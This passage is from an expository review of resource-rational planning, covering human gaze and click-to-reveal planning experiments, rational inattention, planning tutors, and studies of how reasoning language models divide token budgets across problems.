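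Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that some of the looking happens after the decision. Because the eyes move faster than the hand, someone who has just decided on the left-hand snack may look at it before pressing the key. In their model, looking has no influence on the choice, yet the last snack a person looks at is usually the one they choose. They fitted the model only to choices and response times, but it also predicted how people's gaze drifts toward the chosen snack in the last moments of a trial. It correctly predicted that this drift would continue after the key press.

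But this model can't be the whole explanation either. The total time people spent looking at each snack predicted their choices better than it should have if looking had no influence. In trials with two or three looks, a longer first look also made people more likely to choose that snack, which the model doesn't explain. The researchers then combined looking that influences the decision with looking that follows it, but that model again wrongly predicted a larger lead for choices that contradicted the ratings. Noise in the ratings might account for part of this, since some choices that seem to contradict a person's preferences may not.

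The evidence about overall value is also mixed. Jang and colleagues had tested the same prediction using data from the same two-snack experiment, and they found that the effect of looking on choice did increase with the snacks' combined rating. But their measure of that effect differed from the one used by Zylberberg and colleagues, who considered only the last snack a person fixated on. Looking after the decision would affect that measure most.

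These results count against the claim that people's gaze is optimal throughout a decision. Both models treat every look before the key press as an attempt to learn something, but some of the late looks probably aren't. The fitted costs and expectations may also be wrong, because they were estimated partly from those looks. But the reanalysis used only pairs of snacks, so it doesn't challenge the most distinctive findings about three-snack choices, including people's tendency to return to a promising first snack. Those return looks also come early, when people are less likely to have decided.

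An earlier experiment with gambles shows a similar change between early and late looks. Manohar and Husain (2013), in *Attention as foraging for information and value*, had 17 people choose between two gambles, each with a chance of winning and a stake. The four numbers were so small and faint that people had to look straight at each one to read it. Early on, people looked where they could reduce their uncertainty most. Later they looked toward the better gamble, and nearly 80% of the time the last number they looked at belonged to the gamble they chose. Manohar and Husain interpret the late looks as part of deciding whether to accept the current option or search further. But people who had already decided would produce the same pattern.

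If some of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision, then controlling where people look should change their choices less than the link suggests. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments that controlled gaze, for example by showing one product for longer. These methods typically raised a 50% chance of choosing an item to between 52% and 54%. By contrast, a widely used model of gaze and choice often requires assuming that people discount whatever they aren't looking at by 70%.

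### Making people click to plan

Eye tracking works for studying how people choose between snacks because all the options are on the screen. It is less useful for planning, where much of what a person considers is several steps ahead and exists only in their head. Their final choice doesn't reveal much about what they considered either. One route-planning puzzle had eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion orders in which a person could examine the stops.

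Researchers therefore hide the information and make people click to see it. In the original version, called Mouselab, people might choose between apartments by uncovering one fact at a time, such as the rent or the size. In 2022, seven researchers, including two who had worked on the three-snack model, published four experiments that used the same idea to study planning.

In the first experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web, making three moves on each of 25 trials. Each stop hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. People could click on a stop to reveal its value, but only if it was next to the start or to a stop they had already revealed. After each click they had to wait three seconds. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked, and their points earned them money.

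The researchers treated each click as one computation and calculated the ideal policy from a metalevel decision process, with a fixed penalty per click that they fitted to each person. On average, people scored 0.92 points less per trial than the best possible policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. People continued along the most promising route 81.5% of the time, compared with 75% to 100% for the ideal policy, depending on the penalty, and 52% for random clicking.

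Like the ideal policy, people were more likely to stop planning when the best route they had found was well ahead of the next best. But this lead affected their decisions much less than it should have. The simple rule of continuing to examine the most promising route did nearly as well as the ideal policy in this puzzle. The rule better described the behavior of 41 people, and the ideal policy better described that of 45.

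The second experiment, with 298 people, distinguished between the two explanations by changing where the large gains and losses were. The spider now had four separate paths of five stops each. In one version, the large gains and losses could appear only at the first stop on each path, so the best plan was to check the start of every path. In another, they could appear only at the last stop, so the best plan was to follow a path to its end before trying the next. In a third, they could appear anywhere. People changed the order of their clicks to suit each version, and no single simple rule could explain all three.

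In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any stop from the start. When the largest values were at the ends of the routes, people usually looked there first and worked backward. This is striking because people often neglect distant consequences in everyday life, though here they had practice and immediate feedback. When the values were equally spread, people kept to the order in which the spider would travel. They clicked on a stop only after clicking on the one before it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the ideal policy, but this hardly affected their scores.

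People kept this habit in the last experiment, in which 93 people planned a cheap road trip and had to type a city's name to see its hotel price. They looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, but did so more often when it was more useful. Planning forward may be easier because imagining what an action will lead to is usually simpler than working out which action could have led to a given result. In seven of the eight settings across all the experiments, the ideal policy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of simple rules did.

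*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* acknowledges that process-tracing methods might disturb the decisions they are meant to record. In these experiments, a click gives a definite answer that stays on the screen, whereas a person planning a real trip has to estimate the prices and remember them. The experiments therefore show that people can choose well what to examine when the puzzle is small and they don't have to remember anything, but not that they plan equally well in their heads.

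*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports that players think longer about a move when they stand to gain more from thinking. Thinking time measures how much players thought, but not which moves they considered.

### Paying for information by the bit

Economists have a different way to model limited attention, called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. It doesn't list the steps of thinking. Instead, the agent pays a price for each unit of information it uses, and it maximizes

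$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] - k\,I(a;s)$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, $a$ is the agent's choice, and $k$ is the penalty per bit of $I(a;s)$, which measures how closely the choice depends on the situation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

For example, suppose $10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and information costs $5 per bit. Guessing is free and earns $5 on average. Finding out for certain takes one bit, so it earns $10 minus $5, which is no better than guessing. The best policy is to learn just enough to be right 80% of the time. This takes about 0.28 bits and earns an average of $8 minus $1.39, or $6.61.

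Lieder and Griffiths describe several puzzles that rational inattention can explain. Consumers may not cut their spending as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free, because checking takes attention. Adding an option to a list can also make people more likely to choose one of the existing options. The new option may give them a reason to gather information that turns out to favor an existing one.

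Rational inattention differs from the snack and spider models in how the agent gets its information. The agent at the doors can choose any kind of signal, including one that is right exactly 80% of the time. In the model of Callaway and colleagues, a person can sample the value of only one snack at a time, so the model predicts where they will look and in what order. The basic form of rational inattention predicts how often people will make each choice, but it doesn't describe a sequence of steps that could be compared with their eye movements.

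In rational inattention, the penalty for getting information also depends on how much the agent learns, not on how hard it is to find out. Lifting a cup to see whether a coin is heads gives one bit, and so does working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. With a fixed penalty per bit, both are penalized equally, although the second takes far more computation. Rational inattention is therefore better suited to studying which facts people notice than which calculations they do.

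### Can any behavior be made to look rational?

Critics of resource-rational analysis object that nobody can directly measure how much effort a thought takes. If researchers choose that amount after seeing what people did, they may be able to make almost any behavior look ideal.

A researcher can easily explain different amounts of thinking as ideal. Suppose a person stops after three clicks, when a fourth would have gained her one point on average. The researcher can conclude that she would give up more than a point to avoid another click. If she had made six clicks, the researcher could conclude that she would give up less. If the researcher estimates this value separately for each person, neither result counts against the claim that she planned ideally.

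It is much harder to explain what people think about by adjusting the cost of thinking. If a stop on the spider's web couldn't change a person's route whatever it contained, clicking it isn't worth any cost above zero. A single cost per click also can't explain why people check the first stops in one puzzle and the last stops in another. That difference has to come from the puzzles, and the ideal policy predicted it. Callaway and colleagues had a similar safeguard. They used the same costs for choices between two snacks and among three, and the differences between the two kinds of choice followed from the model.

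Researchers can also set the charge for each click themselves. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes a version of the spider puzzle with a high or low charge per click and a wide or narrow range of rewards. The paper uses these four conditions to test whether people learn to adjust how much they plan. People may also find clicking tiresome, which the experimenters don't control. But they should still click less when the charge is high, and if they didn't, that would be evidence against the theory.

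In some tests of this kind, people's behavior has departed from the ideal. In one type of experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn more by making many correct judgments quickly. The payments determine how long they should spend on each judgment. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much information before they answer, although psychologists have often concluded that people decide too quickly.

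Researchers can also adjust parts of these models other than the penalty for thinking. The snack models depend heavily on how good people expect the snacks to be, which Jang and colleagues assumed and Callaway and colleagues fitted. In the spider experiments, the ideal policy matched people's clicks considerably better once the researchers added a preference for planning forward. Each addition is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can always add something else to it. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that looking at a snack after choosing it could also count as ideal if it helped people reach for the snack.

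Lieder and Griffiths reply that they are offering a method for studying the mind, not claiming that the mind is rational. Researchers start with an ideal strategy because it makes precise predictions, then look for the reasons people depart from it. For example, they discovered people's preference for planning forward only because the ideal policy didn't have it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, also defends starting with an ideal model and using its errors to identify constraints such as limits on memory.

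This is a good defense of the method, but if researchers keep revising the assumptions until the ideal strategy fits, the fit is no longer evidence that people think ideally. One critic has argued that such evidence would require models with nothing left to adjust, and that very few papers use them. Researchers could test this in practice by measuring how a person weighs time and effort and what they expect in one task, then using the same numbers to predict what that person will examine in a different task.

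## Experiments that change how people plan

In the click-to-reveal puzzles, researchers can calculate which stop a person should examine next and see which one the person examines. They can then try to teach better planning and measure whether it changes people's thinking as well as their scores.

### Turning a strategy into a flowchart

Even for a small puzzle, the ideal strategy is a table that lists the best click for each of millions of belief states, which is too long for anyone to follow. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents a program that shortens such a table.

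The researchers recorded the ideal strategy's clicks on 64 puzzles. They gave the program a vocabulary of about 14,000 yes-or-no descriptions, such as whether a stop was on the highest level among those still hidden. The program grouped similar clicks together and looked for a short logical rule that picked out the ideal clicks. If no short rule scored well enough, it dropped the group that was hardest to describe and tried again. The researchers then converted the rule by hand into a flowchart of plain questions.

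They tested the flowcharts on a version of the spider puzzle in which a monkey climbs a tree in three moves and each click deducts one point. When the largest gains and losses were at the top, the flowchart was to check the top stops until one showed +48, then go there. This averaged 39.2 points, against 40.0 for the ideal strategy. When gains and losses were equally large at every level, the flowchart was more complicated and fell further short of the ideal strategy, averaging 7.0 points against 9.3.

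Each arrangement had its own experiment, with 119 to 157 participants after exclusions. Half the participants saw the flowchart while they played. The table gives medians, except for the effect size, which is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread between people.

| Largest gains and losses | Clicks that matched the flowchart, without and with it | Score as a share of the ideal, without and with it | Effect size for scores |
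|---|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 47% and 74% | 83% and 92% | 0.48 |
| At the first step | 45% and 66% | 76% and 81% | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Equal at every step | 34% and 54% | 43% and 67% | 0.66 |

The flowchart helped least when the best plan was to check the nearest stops first, which people tend to do anyway.

These experiments show that people can follow a computed strategy, but not that they would plan differently without the flowchart. The flowchart groups earned their bonus for following the flowchart, while the other groups earned theirs for scoring well. This probably made the flowchart groups follow it more closely, but it also makes their higher scores more impressive, because they weren't paid for scoring well. Even so, many people often departed from the flowchart. With the most complicated one, only a quarter of people matched it on more than 80% of their clicks.

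### Correcting the thinking or the result

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, used a tutoring program that corrected people's planning as they practiced, then took the help away. After each click, the program calculated how much worse the click was than the best one available:

$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q(b,c') - Q(b,c)$$

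Here $Q(b,c)$ is a person's expected score, minus the points deducted for clicking, if they perform computation $c$ in belief state $b$ and plan ideally from then on. After a poor click, the program highlighted the stops the person should have examined and made them wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Moving the spider without any planning led to a 42-second wait. An ideal planner averages about 40 points on this puzzle and a random route averages zero, so people waited roughly one extra second for each point of expected loss.

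A second group received feedback only on their first move. If another direction would have led to a better route, they were told so and had to wait. This resembles how people usually learn from results, but it can penalize good planning. Suppose someone finds +48 at the end of the left-hand route and goes there at once, following the ideal strategy. The two stops on the way are worth −4 and −8, so the route totals 36. The right-hand route, which they sensibly didn't examine, was worth 4 + 8 + 48 = 60. They have to wait about 26 seconds even though they planned perfectly.

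A third group practiced without feedback. After ten practice puzzles, everyone in the first experiment solved 20 more without help. The scores below run from 0 for choosing a route at random to 100 for the ideal strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Feedback on each planning step | Feedback on the move | No feedback | Effect size, planning feedback against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
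| Same puzzle | 94 | 74 | 77 | 0.59 |
| Larger puzzle, immediately afterward | 75 | 57 | 58 | 0.44 |
| Larger puzzle, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 | 0.69 |
| Puzzle with equal gains and losses at every step | 77 | 63 | 59 | 0.61 |
| Road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 | 0.18 |

In the first experiment, which had 151 participants, feedback on moves was no better than no feedback. Feedback on planning mostly changed where people looked first. People who received it began with a possible final stop on 98% of the test puzzles, compared with about 65% in the other two groups. In a statistical analysis, this change accounted for the whole improvement in scores. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people made better decisions without having to think harder.

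Another experiment, with 417 people, tested the wait and the advice separately and together. People scored 88 with both, 78 with only the wait, 72 with only the advice, and 76 with neither. Neither the wait nor the advice alone differed significantly from no feedback. These scores fit better with people needing both than with the researchers' view that the wait is especially important. People may easily forget advice that comes after a mistake if ignoring it has no penalty, whereas the flowcharts stayed on the screen.

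### Whether the training carries over

The larger puzzle in the table was about routing an airplane. It had five steps instead of three, and looking up a value cost three times as much. Distant values still varied most, so it made sense to check the destinations first. People who had trained on the spider puzzle with planning feedback did this, and the advantage remained a day later among the 84% who came back.

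The road trip tested whether people would apply the same idea to a task that looked different. They looked up hotel prices as in the earlier road-trip experiment, but under time pressure, and the trip had to end at a city with an airport. Prices varied much more in the airport cities, so it was again best to start at the end. Almost everyone with planning feedback had learned to do this on the spider puzzle, but on the road trips they checked an airport city first only 46% of the time. People with feedback on their moves did so 39% of the time, as did people with no feedback. Each group had more than 230 people. Planning feedback was significantly but only slightly better than no feedback, and it was not significantly better than feedback on moves.

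Callaway and colleagues think this effect is probably an upper limit on what would carry over to everyday life. Before the road trips, the experimenters asked people what lesson they had learned and how it might help them plan a road trip, whereas in everyday life nobody points out the connection.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the trained strategy in a puzzle where it was no longer especially useful, though it did little harm there. They seem to have acquired a habit of looking at the end first without learning when it helps. The researchers think this problem should be solved before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

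### Teaching strategies for larger problems

For a tutor to correct each step, someone must calculate the best one, which soon becomes too slow as puzzles grow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) simplified the calculation by splitting it into choosing a goal and then planning a route to it. With this split and a faster way of combining stops, Bayesian metalevel policy search could handle puzzles with up to 540 stops in eight hours of computing, up from 36.

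The resulting strategies were taught by demonstration. In the first experiment, 168 people planned flights to one of ten destinations, four to six steps away. Those who watched ten demonstrations of the new strategy averaged 204 points per puzzle, compared with 177 for those who had practiced alone, an effect size of 0.30. People whose tutor gave feedback on each click averaged 167, no better than those who had practiced alone.

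This seems to contradict the success of planning feedback on the airplane puzzle. But the tutor in this experiment could only work on a three-step puzzle, while the people who practiced alone used the full-sized problem. In the experiments of Callaway and colleagues, both groups had practiced on the small puzzle. Planning feedback may still teach something useful, but not enough to make up for less experience with the real task. This experiment also assigned only 42 people to each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

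In the second experiment, every route to a goal passed through a stop with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. The best strategy was to choose a goal, check the risky stop on the way to it, and switch to another goal if the loss was there. People who watched a program demonstrate this strategy averaged −27 points, compared with −103 for those who practiced alone (an effect size of 0.51). The program averages 51, so the demonstrations closed about half of the gap. Demonstrations of a strategy that never switched goals gave no significant benefit, so watching a program plan in an orderly way wasn't enough.

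Later tutors deal with problems a little closer to ordinary decisions. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) covers puzzles where people can't observe everything that matters. People planned better with that tutor than with a similar one that lacked the computed strategy, which suggests that the strategy itself helped, not just having a tutor. In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (2024), Heindrich and Lieder applied the approach to choosing which project to pursue. Their tutor also improved people's strategies, and Heindrich and Lieder call this a first step toward real-world use.

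All these tutors had advantages that an overseer may lack. Their designers knew what counted as a good result, and the puzzles were simple enough for them to calculate a good way of reaching it. The participants had volunteered and had no reason to resist. The tutors could also record participants' clicks, though Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that people may do further planning in their heads, which gets no feedback.

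The experiments also held people's goals fixed by paying them for points, so they can't show whether a new planning habit would change what someone wants. Callaway and colleagues suggest using such feedback in hiring, for example to correct recruiters who look at an applicant's gender before their qualifications. Someone would first have to define a good hire, because the best order for examining the facts depends on that definition.

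### Steering where people look

Experiments that influence people's gaze need less cooperation, because participants don't have to learn anything or know that anyone is steering them. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) asked people to choose between a certain number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. On each trial they secretly made one option the target and followed the person's gaze with an eye tracker. Once the person had looked at the target's side of the screen for at least 0.75 seconds and the other side for at least 0.25, both options disappeared and the person had to choose, so their last look was usually at the target.

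After each choice, the program made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better the next time that kind of trial came up. Over 36 trials, these changes made the two options about equally attractive to the person. People valued a guaranteed 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 283 points when the target was the safe option, and the same as a 50% chance of 266 when the target was the gamble. The effect sizes, measured relative to how much the difference between the two conditions varied across people, were 0.33 with 61 people and 0.26 with 147.

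People didn't spend more total time looking at the targets, so longer viewing can't explain the effect. People also chose correctly on over 95% of the trials where one option was clearly better, which shows that they had time to read the numbers.

The experiment shows that the timing of an interruption affects what people choose, but it is less clear that looking at an option made it more attractive. The researchers controlled when the prompt appeared but not where participants looked. If someone's preference wavers and their gaze follows it, a prompt timed to when they look at the gamble will tend to appear while they favor it. This could produce the same result even if looking didn't affect preference. Gaze does sometimes follow a decision. Zylberberg and colleagues note that people asked to pick the item they don't want look more at that item.

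Experiments that set the viewing time avoid this problem, because the participant's preference can't affect how long each item is shown. According to the review *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, people are 6% to 11% more likely to choose an item they have seen for 900 milliseconds than one seen for 300. This is better evidence that viewing time affects choice, although a very short view may leave people less time to identify the item.

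Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether looking at an option for longer is enough to change a choice. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which people judged which of two faces was more attractive. Making them turn their eyes toward one face more often shifted their preference toward it by about 10%, but showing it for longer without any eye movement did not. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Can longer gaze duration determine risky investment decisions*, found that looking time did affect investment choices. They conclude that it matters when people have no clear preference, and the options' expected value also influenced the choices. Controlling where people look can therefore change a close decision, but there is much less reason to think it could change a firm one.

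## Experiments on how reasoning models divide their effort

Reasoning models often write far more than a problem requires, which researchers call overthinking. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model the easiest problems from a standard set of competition mathematics, and it wrote about 1,200 tokens on each. After they trained it to save effort on easy problems, it wrote about 620 tokens per problem and still got 96% of them right.

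Overthinking does more harm when a model has to divide one budget among several problems.

### One token budget for a whole exam

Fan and colleagues studied such choices with their exams of five, ten and twenty mathematics questions. They tested seven openly released models. Five had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the other two were the much stronger Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. The researchers told the models to score as many points as possible and had them give their final answers in a separate step that didn't count toward the token limit.

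The researchers built 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions in different orders and with different points. They could then measure what the models' effort depended on, using correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two things are unrelated. The order in which models worked on the questions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the order on the page, and this hardly changed with the length of the exam. The correlations for effort, measured in tokens per question, did change:

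| Correlation between effort and | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The negative correlations mean that the models tended to use fewer tokens on later questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on an average of four questions when given five, but only eight when given twenty. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five of the twenty.

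Skipping questions makes sense if the budget is small and the model skips the right ones. To test whether models chose well, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with a limit of about 41,000 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points earned per token, counting a question as worth zero if the model still got it wrong. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that models worked on overlapped 59% with the best selection of the same size, which is what chance would produce, and 76% with the questions at the top of the page. The models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger limit.

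The ranking came from one attempt per question, so it is noisy, which would pull the overlap toward chance. But noise wouldn't explain why the models favored the top of the page. In another test, which doesn't depend on the ranking, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hard questions first than with the easy ones first when the hardest questions were worth the fewest points. They could have avoided this by starting further down the page. Most of the smaller models scored about the same either way.

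Fan and colleagues also compared the models' own division of the budget with an equal split, in which the model saw each question alone and had the same number of tokens for each. On five-question exams, the models did 2.6 points better when they divided the budget themselves. On twenty-question exams they did 5 points worse, and all seven models scored lower. Some of that drop may come from seeing all twenty questions at once, which the equal split avoided.

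### Telling models to plan

Fan and colleagues tried to get models to plan by telling them that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should divide their budget wisely. On twenty-question exams, this instruction raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%. But they still mostly followed the order on the page, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08 because they spread their effort more evenly without directing it toward the questions worth most. A hint that they could skip questions had a smaller effect, and a suggestion to recheck answers didn't help.

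Four of the models showed the same pattern when they had to predict the output of short computer programs. They took the questions almost exactly in order, with a correlation of 0.99. Planning barely changed how many questions they reached, perhaps because the budget covered only about three typical solutions.

Planning also uses some of the budget it is meant to save, a trade-off that Horvitz and Breese analyzed in 1990. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues measured it in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), using questions about financial reports. They compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with a system that used the same model to plan, check and repair its answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call was right 18% of the time, while the planning system was almost never right because it had no tokens left for an answer. Planning began to help at a budget somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500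 tokens.

### Judging a problem before starting it

Models spent more tokens on harder questions in the exams. Fan and colleagues think this happened because a model keeps going once it is in the middle of a hard question, not because it judged the difficulty in advance. A model that judged difficulty in advance should also use it to decide where to start. But the correlation between a question's difficulty and its place in the working order was −0.03 on the shortest exams and 0.18 on the longest, so models put off hard questions at most slightly.

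They also cite the weaker correlation between difficulty and effort on longer exams, which is less convincing evidence. If a model runs out of tokens halfway through, it spends nothing on the remaining questions, easy or hard, and that lowers the correlation regardless of how the model judged their difficulty.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested advance judgment directly. They gave a model about 30 problems and half the tokens it had used when it attempted them all earlier. Before starting, it had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and how many tokens each would get. They tested 20 models, including some from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families, on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. They then worked out how many problems each plan would have solved, based on the earlier attempts, and calculated

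$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

where $V$ is the number solved under the model's plan, under a random order, or under the best possible plan. If a random order would solve 8 problems and the best plan 14, a plan that solved 11 would have an efficiency of 0.5.

The average efficiency was 0.10 when only the total budget applied, so the models' choices were barely better than random. When the token limits that the models had set for each problem also applied, the average fell to −0.60. In the example, a score of −0.60 means solving between four and five problems, compared with eight in a random order.

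The models' token estimates caused much of this drop. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept the chosen problems and their order but divided the budget equally among them, they recovered 57% of the loss, so the models would have done better without making estimates. The problem persisted even when the model had solved every question before.

The binding rule is harsh, however. A model that allowed 2,000 tokens for a problem got no credit if its earlier attempt had used 2,001, although it might have finished sooner had it known the limit. The researchers never had the models carry out their plans, so −0.60 may exaggerate how badly they would have done. The figure of 0.10 doesn't depend on the individual limits.

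Turning on extended reasoning generally made models better at solving the problems, but not consistently better at choosing among them. It did help models recognize unanswerable questions. Across ten models, the share of these questions that they left out of their plans rose from 26% to 47%.

### When a model can ration but doesn't

The exam study didn't include the strongest closed models, which only their developers can run. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller ones on a different kind of budget. Each model worked through 60 mathematical problems of eight types and could write reusable scripts for only three of the types. Three types made up about 85% of the problems. The best approach is to wait until a type appears a second time before writing a script for it.

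Wang and Xu also presented the same sequences as a game in which colored balls appeared one at a time and the model could keep three colors. They tested two intermediate versions as well. In one, the model claimed problem types without writing code, and in the other, it had to write code but got credit whether or not the code worked. The table shows how often the models spent part of their budget on a type or color the first time they saw it.

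| Model | Colored balls | Problems, no code | Code that need not work | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |

All four models could ration a budget well in the ball game, but they failed to do so when they had to build the scripts. During the game, Opus wrote in its reasoning, "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep." When it was writing scripts, it wrote about the problem in front of it and mentioned the budget only when it was nearly gone. According to Wang and Xu, the models did not consider waiting. If their written reasoning is a fair guide, they spent the budget badly because of what they were thinking about, not because they couldn't work out a better plan.

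Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller open model to wait in the ball game, and its rate of choosing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The model also waited when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but it was no better at deciding which scripts to write.

This budget limited the number of scripts, not tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol would divide their reasoning across an exam. It does show that a more capable model can still ration its budget badly, even if it rations well elsewhere.

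### Rewarding accuracy and charging for tokens

Developers can also build the price of thinking into training. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a chain of thought $z$ with $l(z)$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x) - 0.1 \log l(z)$$

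The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term penalizes length. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise that probability to 0.90, and 200 tokens raise it to 0.95. The longer reasoning adds 0.054 to the benefit and 0.069 to the penalty, so the shorter reasoning gets the higher reward.

The researchers had a model write four chains of thought for each question, trained it on the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process. Three small models trained this way used 20% to 37% fewer tokens than with the two comparison methods, at similar accuracy. As in DeepSeek's training, though, the reward covers the whole chain of thought, not each step.

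Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, left the model alone and trained a separate program to decide how much work each question should get. Their system has the model answer a question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and takes the most common answer. To stay within an average budget, it charges a price $\lambda$ for each answer and picks the number $b$ with the largest value of

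$$\text{accuracy}(x,b) - \lambda b$$

Suppose going from one answer to four raises the chance of getting a question right from 50% to 70%. With a penalty of 0.05 per answer, the three extra answers add 0.20 to the accuracy and 0.15 to the total penalty, so they are worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.08, they add 0.24 to the total penalty, so they aren't. Raising the penalty until the average number of answers fits the budget gives the best division over the whole set of questions.

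The best division allotted one answer to each of the easiest and the hopeless questions, and many to each question in between. The separate program learned to predict this division fairly well from simple features, such as the length of the question and how uncertain the model was on a quick first pass. So there are signs, before the main work starts, of which questions deserve effort, though models make little use of them in their own plans.

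Zhai and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 12.8% on competition mathematics at a matched budget, but that figure is too high. It comes from a test with a budget of three answers per question, where the adaptive policy used 2.58 on average and the fixed policy used only two, because three wasn't one of the options. Compared with a policy that hands out extra answers at random and uses 2.98 on average, the adaptive policy's gain is about 8%.

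### Teaching a model to choose how long to think

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) had the model choose between almost no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning with the first word of its response. During training, a correct answer earned a reward of up to 1.3 with almost no reasoning and up to 1.2 with short reasoning, but both rewards shrank with each token. A correct answer with long reasoning always earned 1. Almost no reasoning therefore earned the most for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, short reasoning for those between about 800 and 3,000, and long reasoning for anything longer. An answer that ran over the limit for its option counted as wrong.

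A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to skip almost all reasoning mostly on the easiest problems and to reason at length mostly on the hardest. It used 76% fewer tokens on simple word problems outside its training data, but only 12% fewer on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Because it chose how much to reason before it started reasoning, it must have judged difficulty in advance.

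In an earlier, failed attempt, Kassenaar and colleagues trained the model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and it soon chose the same option for every puzzle. Extra reasoning almost never solved a puzzle that short reasoning couldn't, so the model had almost nothing to gain by varying its choice. To learn when to think longer, a model needs training problems where thinking longer helps.

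Shim and colleagues gave correct answers a bonus that shrank as the reasoning grew longer, and shrank faster on problems the original model usually solved. They wanted to avoid what they call the "efficiency tax", where training for brevity also removes reasoning that hard problems need. One earlier method cut the tokens used on AIME problems by 44% but lowered the success rate from 46% to 36%. With their method, the rate rose to 56%, and the model still used fewer tokens than before.

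The new reward may explain little of that rise. In the same tests, a model trained on the same problems without any adaptive reward scored 58% on the AIME problems and used even fewer tokens. The adaptive reward helped more on easier questions, where the model trained with it matched the other model's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens.

| Training | Test | Accuracy, before and after | Average use, before and after |
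|---|---|---|---|
| De Sabbata and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Four sets of science, logic and mathematics questions | 63.7% and 64.4% | 148 and 96 tokens |
| Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Competition mathematics | 51.7% and 56.2% | 2.00 and 1.87 answers |
| Kassenaar and colleagues, 1.5B model | Competition mathematics | 79.6% and 78.2% | 4,796 and 2,811 tokens |
| Shim and colleagues, 1.5B model | AIME 2024, best of three attempts | 46% and 56% | 14,195 and 10,236 tokens |

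All of these methods treat each question separately. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three-problem exams with one shared budget. Before each problem, the model had to either predict roughly how many tokens it would need or skip the problem. It earned a point only if both its answer and its prediction were correct.

With 512 tokens for the whole exam, the untrained model averaged 0.55 correct answers when the easy problems came first, but only 0.15 when the hard ones did. After training it averaged 1.08 and 0.93, so its score depended much less on the order. Rewarding correct answers alone worked slightly better at the 1,024-token budget used in training. The predictions helped at 512 tokens, a limit the model hadn't been trained with. The model had to take the problems in order, and they were all worth the same, so it never had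 to learn to look for the most valuable question.

### Token caps and length targets

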